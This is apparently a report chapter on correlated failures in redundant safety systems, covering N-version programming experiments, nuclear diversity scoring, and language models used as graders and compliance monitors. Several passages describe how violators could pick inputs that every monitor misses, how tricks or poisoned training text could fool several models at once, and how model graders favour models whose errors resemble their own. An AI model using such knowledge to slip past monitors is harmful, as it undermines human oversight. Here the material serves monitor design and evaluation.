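Students wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system. Nine came from the University of Virginia and 18 from the University of California, Irvine. Each program had to read a set of radar points, check them against 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. An earlier experiment had already exposed the ambiguities in the specification, so the specification was unlikely to cause shared mistakes. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another.

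Each program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested 28th program. A program failed a test if any of its 241 output values was wrong.

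Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But there were 1,255 inputs on which two or more programs failed:

| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates imply that there would have been about 127 such inputs, a tenth of the actual number. The statistical test measures this gap in standard deviations:

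z = (observed − expected) ÷ standard deviation

A z of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. Knight and Leveson got 100.51.

Some pairs failed together much more often than the total suggests. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from California, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the two versions would probably have had none in common. A system that used version 20 as a backup for version 8 would have failed as often as version 8 alone.

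The programs contained 45 faults, and about half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, more than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees, not only when it is 0. This mistake caused one program to fail 231 times and another to fail 37 times, and the first program also failed in all 37 of those cases.

But a shared mistake did not always cause many shared failures. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. This mistake made each of their programs fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one program fail on the same input only eight times. An auditor who knows that two systems share a fault still does not know how often they fail together.

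### The dispute over the students' programs

Most of the published criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson quote the critics' objections and answer them one by one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics argued that the experiment was a casual classroom exercise instead of real N-version programming. They said that 200 acceptance tests were too few, that the problem was too small to allow much diversity, and that the students had followed no common development standard. A UCLA study with stricter rules had produced six programs in six languages, and the 82 faults found before acceptance included only one identical pair.

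Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates, and that UCLA had also used students. The six-language study had counted identical faults, which does not show how often programs fail together, because Knight and Leveson had found that faults in unrelated parts of two programs could also make both fail on the same input. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms in detail, which left its programmers less room to differ.

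The most useful evidence in this dispute comes from a later NASA-led experiment, which Eckhardt and colleagues describe in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Programmers at four universities wrote 20 versions, using a method close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics, John Kelly, was on the research team. According to Knight and Leveson, this experiment also rejected independence. This makes the original result hard to blame on careless procedure.

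The criticism about scale is harder to dismiss. The original programs were at most about a thousand lines long, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson had acknowledged that their result might not extend to other applications. They had said it showed that calculations based on independence could overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the technique was useless.

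### Why separate work doesn't make failures independent

The year before Knight and Leveson's paper appeared, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) explained in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that programs could fail together even if their programmers had no contact, because some inputs are harder than others for everyone.

Different teams might write many different programs for the same specification. The difficulty of an input x, written θ(x), is the proportion of those possible programs that would fail on it. Eckhardt and Lee called this the "intensity" of coincident errors, and it was later renamed. If two teams work separately, their programs are like two random draws from the possible programs, so the chance that both fail on x is θ(x)².

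The system will face many inputs, so the next step is to average over them, giving more weight to the common ones. The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

expected P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second measures how unevenly the difficulty is spread and cannot be negative.

Suppose that 10% of inputs are hard, with a 10% chance of failure on each, and that no program ever fails on the rest. The average failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so multiplying gives

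0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

But both programs can fail only on the hard inputs, so the true figure is

0.1 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 0.001

which is ten times higher. The variance, 0.0009, accounts for the difference. Once one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the other fails too is 10% instead of 1%. In the terms of the beta-factor model, this is a beta of about 9% between two programs with no part in common.

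The extra term disappears only if every input is equally difficult, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications. High average reliability does not remove it. In one of their invented examples, about 99% of inputs cause no program to fail, and the hardest inputs cause only 10% of programs to fail. A majority-voting system would still need 17 versions to reach a failure probability below one in a billion, compared with five if failures were independent.

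Verification layers could have the same problem. Suppose that six layers each miss 30% of violations on average, as in the example at the start, but that half of all violations are easy, with a 10% chance of being missed by each layer, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The chance that all six layers miss a violation is then

(0.5 × 0.1⁶) + (0.5 × 0.5⁶) = 0.0078

or about 0.8%, more than ten times the 0.07% that independence gives. No component has been shared and no single event has disabled several layers. A short training run by a handful of people would be hard for a power monitor to detect because the signal is small, and hard for interviewers to uncover because there are few witnesses.

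### When different methods find different things hard

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that both programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, removed that assumption. They gave each development method its own difficulty function. One method might use a particular language and set of algorithms, for example, and the other a different language and different algorithms. For a program from method A and another from method B, the result is

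expected P(both fail) = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, negative if they tend to be easy for B, and zero if there is no tendency either way. In the following table, each method again has a 10% chance of failing on 10% of inputs and never fails on the rest.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Covariance | Both fail |
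|---|---|---|
| All | +0.0009 | 0.001 |
| Half | +0.0004 | 0.0005 |
| One tenth | 0 | 0.0001 |
| None | −0.0001 | 0 |

The programs are equally reliable in every row, but the probability that both fail ranges from 0.001 to zero. This is the best theoretical argument for deliberate diversity. Two teams that only work separately stay in the top row, while teams with usefully different methods can move down the table, and their programs may fail together less often than independent programs would.

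Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, think it reasonable to expect some benefit of this kind, because two methods will never have exactly the same difficulties. They are much more cautious about the bottom row. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation when they applied their model to data from Knight and Leveson's programs. They found a negative one in another experiment, but Littlewood, Popov and Strigini call that case rather contrived and see no current way to justify assuming a negative correlation in a real system.

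Using a different second method is also not enough if that method is much worse. Suppose method B has a 15% chance of failure on the inputs that are hard for A, and a much higher chance on a separate set of inputs. The two methods have very different weaknesses, but a program from each would fail together with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.0015, compared with 0.001 for two programs from method A.

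The same reasoning applies to functional diversity, which the National Research Council committee had treated as the more promising kind. Two systems that measure different quantities are less likely to suffer the same physical breakdown, but their designers may still find the same situations hard to handle. Littlewood and colleagues therefore ask for positive evidence of low correlation here too. An auditor who paired a power monitor with staff interviews would still have to test whether the two methods miss different violations.

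### What the British nuclear industry's research found

British nuclear companies paid for research on which design decisions produce useful differences, through the Diverse Software Project, or DISPO. The NRC devotes a section of NUREG/CR-7007 to this research. In a report for the project, Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *A discussion of practices for enhancing diversity in software designs*, concluded that existing knowledge did not support any strong general recommendations. They did offer some practical advice:

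- Keep the development teams apart. This is the most basic decision, and sometimes it may also be the most effective.
- If two methods are equally good as far as anyone knows, use one for each system. On average, this is better than using either method twice.
- Start with requirements and algorithms, since differences there tend to produce further differences in the code.
- Also use different processors and supporting software. Developers have little control over faults in these, and the report calls different hardware "virtually mandatory".

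On the last point, Littlewood and Strigini argue that a flaw in one type of computer can affect two different programs at once, because some external events strain both of the computers running them. A flood of incoming data, for example, could overload the operating systems of two AI monitors that have no application code in common. A designer might otherwise expect such a flaw to rarely affect both monitors at once, because different programs make different demands on the computer.

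The project also explained why counting such decisions is a poor guide to reliability. Managers have teams work differently in the hope that they will write different programs, which will contain different faults and so fail on different inputs. Only the last of these differences protects against the programs failing together, and each difference may fail to produce the next. Two teams may use different languages and still overlook the same rare case. Conversely, two programs with the same fault may fail on different inputs because the rest of their code differs.

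The benefits of different kinds of diversity also don't necessarily add up. If two teams already use different algorithms, giving them different design methods as well may bring no further benefit, or may do harm by forcing one team to use unfamiliar tools. NUREG/CR-7007 adds points for each credited difference, so its total rises in either case.

### Measured gains from combining versions

Software experiments have generally found that combining versions lowers the failure rate, but by very different amounts. The table uses figures from Knight and Leveson's reply to compare the average failure rate of a single version with that of three versions combined by voting.

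| Experiment | Versions | One version | Majority of three | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, three specifications | 18 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 1.4 times |
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 0.0007 | 0.00004 | 18 times |
| NASA follow-up | 20 | 0.006 | 0.0002 | 30 times |

The UCLA inputs may have been chosen for their difficulty, so the first row could understate the benefit in ordinary use. The NASA figure is also uncertain. Bishop (1995) says in *Review of Software Design Diversity* that an unbiased estimate gave only a fourfold improvement.

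In Knight and Leveson's experiment, voting among three programs cut the average failure rate 18-fold. Based on the individual failure rates, voting would have reduced failures to about one in a million if the programs had failed independently, but the actual rate was more than thirty times higher. Results also varied widely between groups, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

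Better development can increase the gain. Bishop reports that, in a later flight-control experiment with stricter rules and more testing, an average group of three failed about 13 times less often than a single version. Allowing the voting system to correct errors raised that factor to about 58. He attributes the improvement mainly to better programs with fewer common faults, so both quality and diversity contributed.

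Bishop also describes a cause of joint failure that no comparison of development teams would reveal. Suppose a program reports an alarm if any of several conditions is true. If it wrongly evaluates one condition as false, the error affects the output only when all the others are false. That happens at the same moment in every version, because they all receive the same inputs. If errors inside two programs occur independently but affect the output only during the same 10% of the time, the programs fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

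This is a special case of Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which the hard inputs are the ones that expose errors. Knight and Leveson's anti-missile program had many steps of this type, so Bishop suggests it could be something of a worst case. That is a fair reason not to apply its exact numbers elsewhere. But the NASA program left little room for this effect, and its versions still failed together too often.

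Failures can also be negatively dependent. In a reactor-protection experiment, Bishop's team found pairs of faults that almost never caused a joint failure, because one program erred only by producing a 1 when the correct answer was 0, and the other only by producing a 0 when the correct answer was 1. An auditor could look for the same pattern in two monitors, but would need to know which way each one fails, which the NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet does not cover.

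### Why a diversity score cannot give a joint failure probability

To calculate the chance that two systems will fail together, an analyst needs the failure probability of each and the covariance of their difficulties. The worksheet records how the systems differ but includes none of these quantities, and the formula does not depend on which inputs are difficult for either system.

Knight and Leveson's data show how much can be lost this way. Version 20 failed on every input that caused version 8 to fail, but it never failed together with version 9. Versions 8 and 9 both came from Virginia students who used the same language, compiler and specification. If each were compared with version 20 on the worksheet, they would get the same marks for people, equipment and signals, and only differences in their algorithms could separate them. Even then, the marks would not show which algorithm failed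 on the same inputs as version 20's.

A high score may be a reason to expect a lower covariance, since an analogue system and a digital one probably have some different weaknesses. But the same score is compatible with every covariance in the table, and no formula can calculate one from the other because the user never entered the necessary information. An auditor who multiplies two failure rates because a pair scored 1.2 is assuming that the covariance is zero, which is a much stronger claim than that the systems differ.

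### Data that would calibrate a score

The most important data would come from testing layers together. Testers could stage many violations, show each one to two AI monitors, and record which monitors caught it.

Suppose each of two monitors misses 100 of 1,000 staged violations. If their misses were independent, about 10 violations would escape both. If 40 escape both, the joint miss rate is 0.04 instead of 0.01, and the covariance is 0.03. Sorting the 40 by size, duration and method of concealment would show which kinds of violations both monitors tend to miss.

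Testing one pair would measure only that pair. To calibrate the worksheet, researchers would need joint results for many pairs with a wide range of scores, including pairs that reviewers had rejected, to see whether higher scores went with lower covariance. To estimate separate weights for the 25 criteria, they would need many more than 25 pairs. They would also need several separately built versions of each kind of monitor, because difficulty is a property of a design method and one version is only one sample of what that method produces.

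Cost has always been the main obstacle to N-version programming, since N versions cost roughly N times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs much cheaper to write, and people have begun experimenting with many versions again. These experiments could supply the numbers that earlier researchers lacked, although programs written by language models may share errors of their own.

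The choice of test violations matters as much as the number. The models average over the inputs a system receives in use, but a state trying to evade detection would choose the hard ones. In the first worked example, both programs fail together on 0.1% of all inputs but on 1% of the hard ones, so an evader who could recognise the hard inputs would be ten times as likely to succeed. Testers should therefore report joint miss rates for each type of violation and have some of the tests designed by people assigned to evade the monitors.

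Very low failure probabilities would still be impractical to demonstrate by testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that a system must pass about 4,600 tests without a failure to give 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand, and 46,000 for once in ten thousand. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Monitors that miss a tenth of violations are much easier to study, since two of them could be tested together in a few thousand trials. But showing with the same 99% confidence that six layers let through fewer than one violation in 100,000 would take about 460,000 trials without a failure.

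Even a successful calibration might not transfer to other verification layers. Littlewood and Strigini warn that an experiment can show how well a design decision worked in one project without showing that it will work in another. Weights fitted to network monitors would therefore need new tests before anyone used them for whistleblower programmes or chip features.

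## Do language models from different developers fail independently?

Language models are a rare case in which researchers can check a claim of diversity against a count of actual failures. Hundreds of models have answered the same benchmark questions, so researchers can see which models fail on the same ones. The results matter for verification because developers already use models to grade and supervise other models, and a verification regime could use them to check compliance reports or search a data centre's logs.

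Two models from different companies would look fairly diverse on the NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet. If an auditor marked, for example, the top criterion for equipment manufacturer, all four life-cycle criteria and different algorithms, the normalized score would be about 0.40. The auditor could enter those marks without seeing either model answer a question.

### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often each pair of models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It covers 349 models and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from the public Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models and 14,042 questions from Stanford's public Helm leaderboard.

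Models that picked wrong answers at random would match about 13% of the time on Hugging Face, where most questions have ten options, and 33% on Helm, where all have four. The actual averages were 42% and 60%. A regression then estimated how many percentage points various features added to the match rate:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | No data |
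| Both models one standard deviation more accurate than average | +5.0 | +13.6 |

On Helm, high accuracy raised the overlap six times as much as a shared developer did. Company and architecture mattered more on Hugging Face, where many entries are adaptations of another developer's base model. A difference in size reduced the overlap there by about two points per standard deviation. In a third test, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the effect of a shared company was too small to distinguish from chance.

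On Helm, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement connecting the two models, so an auditor would probably have given them full credit for coming from different companies. Preckshot warned of a similar problem with relabelled circuit boards.

### Correcting for accuracy

Two accurate models often agree because both are usually right. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) builds on error consistency, a measure that removes this effect. Suppose, for illustration, that two models each judge whether the same 100 reports from AI developers are compliant, and that model A is right on 90 and model B on 80.

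| | Both right | Only A right | Only B right | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected if independent | 72 | 18 | 8 | 2 |
| Observed | 76 | 14 | 4 | 6 |

1. Add the reports on which both models were right to those on which both were wrong. The observed agreement is (76 + 6) ÷ 100 = 0.82.
2. Calculate the agreement expected from accuracy alone: (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 0.2) = 0.74.
3. Subtract the second figure from the first. The excess agreement is 0.08.
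4. Divide by the largest excess possible, 1 − 0.74 = 0.26. The error consistency is 0.31.

A result of 0 means that the models overlap as much as independent ones would, and 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same reports. A negative result means that they tend to fail on different reports. Here the 82% agreement is mostly due to the models' accuracy, but they still make three times as many joint errors as they would if they were independent.

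Many newer studies report a correlation instead. The covariance from Littlewood and Miller's model is 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. Dividing it by the product of the standard deviations of the two language models' errors gives a correlation of 0.04 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4) = 0.33.

On a multiple-choice test, two models can also choose different wrong answers. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, counts this as disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives each option. Suppose the 100 cases were four-option questions and the models chose the same wrong answer on four of the six they both missed. If each model names only one option, the observed agreement falls to 0.80, the expected agreement is 0.72 + (0.02 × 1/3) = 0.727, and CAPA is 0.27.

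Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks. Their preliminary analysis suggested that switching to Mamba, a quite different architecture, might not reverse the trend.

They also found that model graders favour models whose mistakes resemble their own. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions. Across nine graders, the bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. An auditor therefore also needs to compare a grader with the model whose work it grades, such as a model that a developer uses to write its compliance reports.

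### How many independent votes a panel contains

A correlation is easier to interpret as a number of independent votes. For n judges, the usual formula is

effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × average correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel had about 2.2 effective votes (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391)). At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

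All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Human annotators also disagreed on some of the items, so a few of these errors are debatable. But Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on a different task, choosing the better of two responses.

A majority vote can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best of the 15 models scored 90.5% alone. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly.

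Several studies have compared how correlated models are when they come from the same developer or family and when they come from different ones. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine families on two sets of questions. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 model-prompt combinations on labelling products for online shops. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) asked six frontier models to choose the better of two responses.

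| Study | Same developer or family | Different |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The benefit of using a different developer's model ranges from moderate to none. In one small fact-checking experiment, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model even shared more errors with a large Qwen model than a smaller Qwen model did.

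Hossain and colleagues found the highest correlation, 0.56, among GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three companies and were each right more than 90% of the time. The correlation between frontier models and small models that anyone can download was only 0.07. Correlation cannot exceed about 0.5 when one model errs so much more often than the other, but 0.07 is still far below that limit.

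Adding five small judges to the six frontier ones doubled the effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but did not always produce better decisions. The mixed panel was right less often than the three-company panel on one dataset (91.5% versus 93.3%) and more often on another (71.3% versus 68.0%). As with the weak second method in Littlewood and Miller's model, a less reliable judge can lower accuracy by more than its independence raises it.

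### Hard questions or shared blind spots?

Some of this overlap might simply reflect hard questions. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed data from the two leaderboards with a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. Most of the excess overlap disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Eckhardt and Lee's theory would predict this result if the models shared no particular flaw.

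However, the difficulty estimates came from the models' own answers. If every model had learned the same false fact, the analysis would classify the question as hard and find no shared flaw. Jo and colleagues showed this problem by first analysing only OpenAI's models, which appeared almost unrelated. As they added other companies' models, the overlap between OpenAI's models reappeared. The Hugging Face models also formed clusters that matched their origins better than their subject skills, which Jo and colleagues took as evidence of some real shared structure. They could not determine whether the same was true for Helm.

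Difficulty estimates from outside the group explain much less. Kohli used disagreement among the human annotators, which accounted for 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of an independent panel, or 13% with finer categories. Hossain and colleagues used the small models' errors, and the correlation between frontier models barely changed on one dataset and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on the other. Both tests are imperfect, because the questions a frontier model gets wrong may not be the ones that people disagree on or a small model gets wrong.

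A violation that both graders miss goes undetected regardless of why they missed it, so an auditor should count every shared miss. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If the case is hard for every language model, adding a model from a third developer will not help, and the auditor needs another kind of check.

### Programs written by different models

Software provides a more direct comparison with the nuclear evidence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five agent systems running 23 models wrote the anti-missile program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the original entry test and were then tested on a million random cases.

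Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, but two or more of the others failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent. One poor program, which failed 10,469 times, accounts for most of the expected 115, so the ratio understates how closely the others resemble one another. The 17 Rust programs alone had 419 joint failures, compared with five expected under independence.

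Programs in different languages or from different agents often failed on exactly the same inputs. This happened in 81 of the 146 pairs in which the programs were in different languages and both had failures. The proportion was 55% for pairs from different agents and 65% for pairs from the same agent.

The main cause was a geometry mistake. Two of the specification's 15 conditions ask whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

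Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program average comes from the one poor program, which two good partners can outvote. When two members of a group share the geometry mistake, the third cannot outvote them, and the worst groups still failed 419 times.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested a wider range of tasks, with 12 models, 224 programming problems, five languages and three styles of prompt. They measured how much of the improvement expected from independent failures actually appeared when five programs voted:

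| What the five programs share or vary | All the same | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Prompt | 42% | 44% |

Mixing models therefore helped most, but it achieved less than half of the ideal gain, and no combination beat the strongest single model. Overlap also increased on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem allowed. This is a bad sign for monitors, because violations would also be unusual.

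Contrary to the leaderboard results, the stronger models in this study shared fewer failures with other models, apparently because they avoided simple mistakes that the weaker ones had in common. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest frontier models, so the trend might reverse among them. For now, the evidence that more accurate models share more errors is good for multiple-choice questions and fairly good for judging, but it does not extend to programming.

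### Which marks earn credit

For two language models, the evidence supports a very different allocation of points from the one in NUREG/CR-7007:

| Difference | Evidence | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| A second model instead of another copy | 44% of the ideal gain instead of 24% | Yes |
| Capability | Correlation of 0.07 between frontier and small models | Yes, if both are accurate enough |
| Developer | Correlation lower by 0.02 to 0.19 in three comparisons, and no lower in a fourth | A little |
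| Base architecture | Match rate 7.6 points lower on Hugging Face | A little |
| Programming language | 44% instead of 37%, but many pairs still failed identically | A little |
| Prompt | 44% instead of 42%, and no benefit among Hossain and colleagues' judges | Almost none |
| Training data | No direct comparison | None yet |

The worksheet gives its highest life-cycle weight to using a different company, but for language models this has only a small and inconsistent effect. Pairs of models that differed in capability had the lowest correlation, and the worksheet has no line for capability. That result comes from one study, in which most of those pairs also came from different developers. The difference in developer alone is unlikely to explain the result, because frontier models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42.

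Shared training data is an obvious possible cause of shared errors, since many developers probably train their models on much the same text, but none of these studies isolates its effect. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.59 between different models' errors in rough numerical estimates. It lists similar training text, the choice of questions and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes, but cannot separate their effects.

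### Replacing the weights with measurements

Unlike whole protection systems, language models fail often enough that an auditor can test them together without using the worksheet's assumed weights. Chen's reported experiments, which extended to 67 models, cost only about $270.

The auditor should count errors on violations and on compliant cases separately. In the worked example, the six joint errors could be violations that both models passed or honest reports that both rejected. The overlap score is 0.31 either way, but only the passed violations would let a violator escape. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) makes the same point mathematically and treats a combined agreement score as only a preliminary screen.

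Pairs are also not enough when there are more than two graders. Suppose three graders face four equally common types of violation:

| Type of violation | Who misses it in panel 1 | Who misses it in panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Nobody | A, B and C |
| Second | A and B | A |
| Third | A and C | B |
| Fourth | B and C | C |

In both panels, each grader misses half of the violations and each pair jointly misses a quarter, exactly the rate expected if graders failed independently. But in panel 1 at least one grader catches each violation, while in panel 2 all the graders miss the same quarter. Chen found a milder version of this problem in real data. All 67 models failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, although their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% is only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from about 3% to 8%.

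If labelled cases are scarce, comparing the models' ordinary writing can give a rough indication of whether they fail independently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compressed pairs of answers from 38 models. Answers that share patterns compress better together, so the compression gives a measure of how different the models are. The most different pairs of models had about half as much excess overlap in their wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The rank correlation between difference and excess overlap was only −0.22 after allowing for capability and similarity of meaning, so the method could help an auditor choose which pairs to test but could not replace the test.

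Measurements also go out of date. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that users should measure independence again whenever a model changes. Two graders could pass an audit in March and share a new blind spot in April because one developer released an update.

### From benchmark questions to violations

Most of these studies used questions with a known answer and a short list of options. Monitors would look for rare events in long and ambiguous records, where their errors could overlap more or less than in these studies. The amount of overlap already varies between ordinary tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, well above those in the judging studies. None of these results shows how often a language model and a whistleblower programme would miss the same violation.

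The errors in these studies were also accidental, not the result of deliberate evasion. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* warns that tricks that fool one model can also fool others, and that poisoned training text can reach several models at once.

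## Scoring two monitors in one AI data centre

Auditors can test language models together, but for most AI verification hardware they still have to start from the designs. A trial on two monitors in one data centre shows how the NUREG/CR-7007 worksheet scores such designs. One monitor is an attestation feature in the AI chips, and the other is a separate device that records traffic into and out of the data centre.

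The scores are illustrations. They use the worksheet's published weights and formula, but the choice of marks is a matter of judgement.

### Earlier borrowing from nuclear safety

No one seems to have published scores for AI systems on the seven attributes. The nearest precedent is *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which applies nuclear power's idea of diverse, layered defences to frontier AI. It also gives reasons for caution. Reactors are hardware and frontier AI systems are software, so spare hardware helps less with AI, and it is harder to estimate how often an AI safeguard will fail. AI systems can also go wrong in more varied ways.

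These objections apply less to verification devices than to AI models. A network recorder is hardware with one narrow job, so it resembles a reactor's protection system more than a chatbot does.

The NRC's own work on AI mostly concerns its use in the nuclear industry, whereas an auditor of AI agreements would apply nuclear regulators' methods to AI. *Experimental Assessment of a Multi-Class AI/ML Architecture for Real-Time Characterization* (2025), a study of AI that classifies cyber events in a working research reactor, cites the NRC's AI strategic plan for 2023 to 2027 and an NRC technical report on using AI to assess the cybersecurity of nuclear systems.

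### The seven attributes in AI terms

The table sorts the 25 criteria by how well they would transfer from nuclear systems to AI verification. The second column includes examples beyond the two monitors in the trial.

| Attribute | What would count as different | Criteria that carry over | Criteria that need rewording | Criteria that lose their meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | A digital chip feature and an analogue power meter | All three | None | None |
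| Equipment manufacturer | Devices with no important supplier in common | Same maker, different designs; same maker, different versions | Different makers of different designs; different makers of the same design | None |
| Logic processing equipment | An ordinary processor and a chip whose circuits engineers configure for the task | All four | None | None |
| Function | Checking which program ran, and checking what left the building | Response time | Underlying mechanism; purpose | None |
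| Life-cycle | Separate companies, managers, engineers and testers | Company; managers; engineers | Testers, installers or certifiers | None |
| Signal | Power use and network traffic | None | Different quantities through different physical effects; different quantities through the same effect | Same quantity through a separate set of similar sensors |
| Logic | Separately written analysis programs | Algorithms; operating system; language | None | Timing or order of execution |

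On this reading, 16 criteria carry over, seven need rewording and two lose their meaning.

An auditor can count two devices as having different manufacturers only after comparing all the companies that contributed to their chips, not just the brand names. A chip has a designer, a factory and often several outside firms that license parts of the circuit, and any of them could introduce a flaw.

The functional criteria need new wording because a monitor doesn't shut anything down. Its underlying mechanism would be how it detects a violation. The criterion for testers should also cover which government's experts examined each device, since rival states may not accept each other's tests.

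The signal criteria refer to "reactor or process parameters". In a data centre, the equivalent is any trace that computing leaves. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a study of devices that could enforce rules on AI chips, compares several. A record of the instructions sent to a chip is informative if the chip can be trusted to carry them out. Traffic between chips reveals something about the overall computation. Power readings are hard to falsify without physically altering the equipment. Using several independent sources makes evasion harder because the attacker has to falsify all of them.

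A second set of similar sensors protects a reactor from a broken sensor. In an AI data centre, it does little against an operator who sends false traffic down a cable, because both sets will record the same traffic. The order in which programs run matters in a reactor because two computers may encounter the same trigger at the same moment. That order is irrelevant if a verifier examines an AI monitor's records months later.

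A criterion that applies in both fields may still not deserve the points it is given. For example, using a different programming language means the same thing in both, but it did little to prevent shared failures in the experiments with AI-written programs.

### How the chip's attestation works

Attestation relies on two security features that some AI chips already have in some form. Secure boot restricts which software the chip can start. Confidential Computing runs an agreed program in a protected part of the hardware and signs the result. Baker and colleagues describe how the two could produce a workload certificate:

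1. The chip starts with approved system software.
2. It records the code, data and model that it uses.
3. It signs a certificate that links these to the result, for example a trained model.
4. The verifier checks the signature and compares the certificate with what the operator declared.

A signature shows that a certificate is genuine, but not that the operator has handed over every certificate. Baker and colleagues suggest that permanent secure boot could prevent the operator from deleting certificates or failing to create them. Developers have released a limited, open-source version of workload certificates. In a pilot with the developer Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute used existing features to run safety tests confidentially.

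The main advantage of attestation is that the chip has direct access to the code and data. Every other kind of monitor has to infer the computation from outside. But even the chip may have trouble recognising a model or dataset that the operator has disguised.

The main disadvantage is that the verifier has to trust the chip, which the operator or a company in the operator's country may have designed. Chip security features have a poor record. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security certification. Intel says researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's chip security technologies in 2024. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture, and Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

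### How the network recorder works

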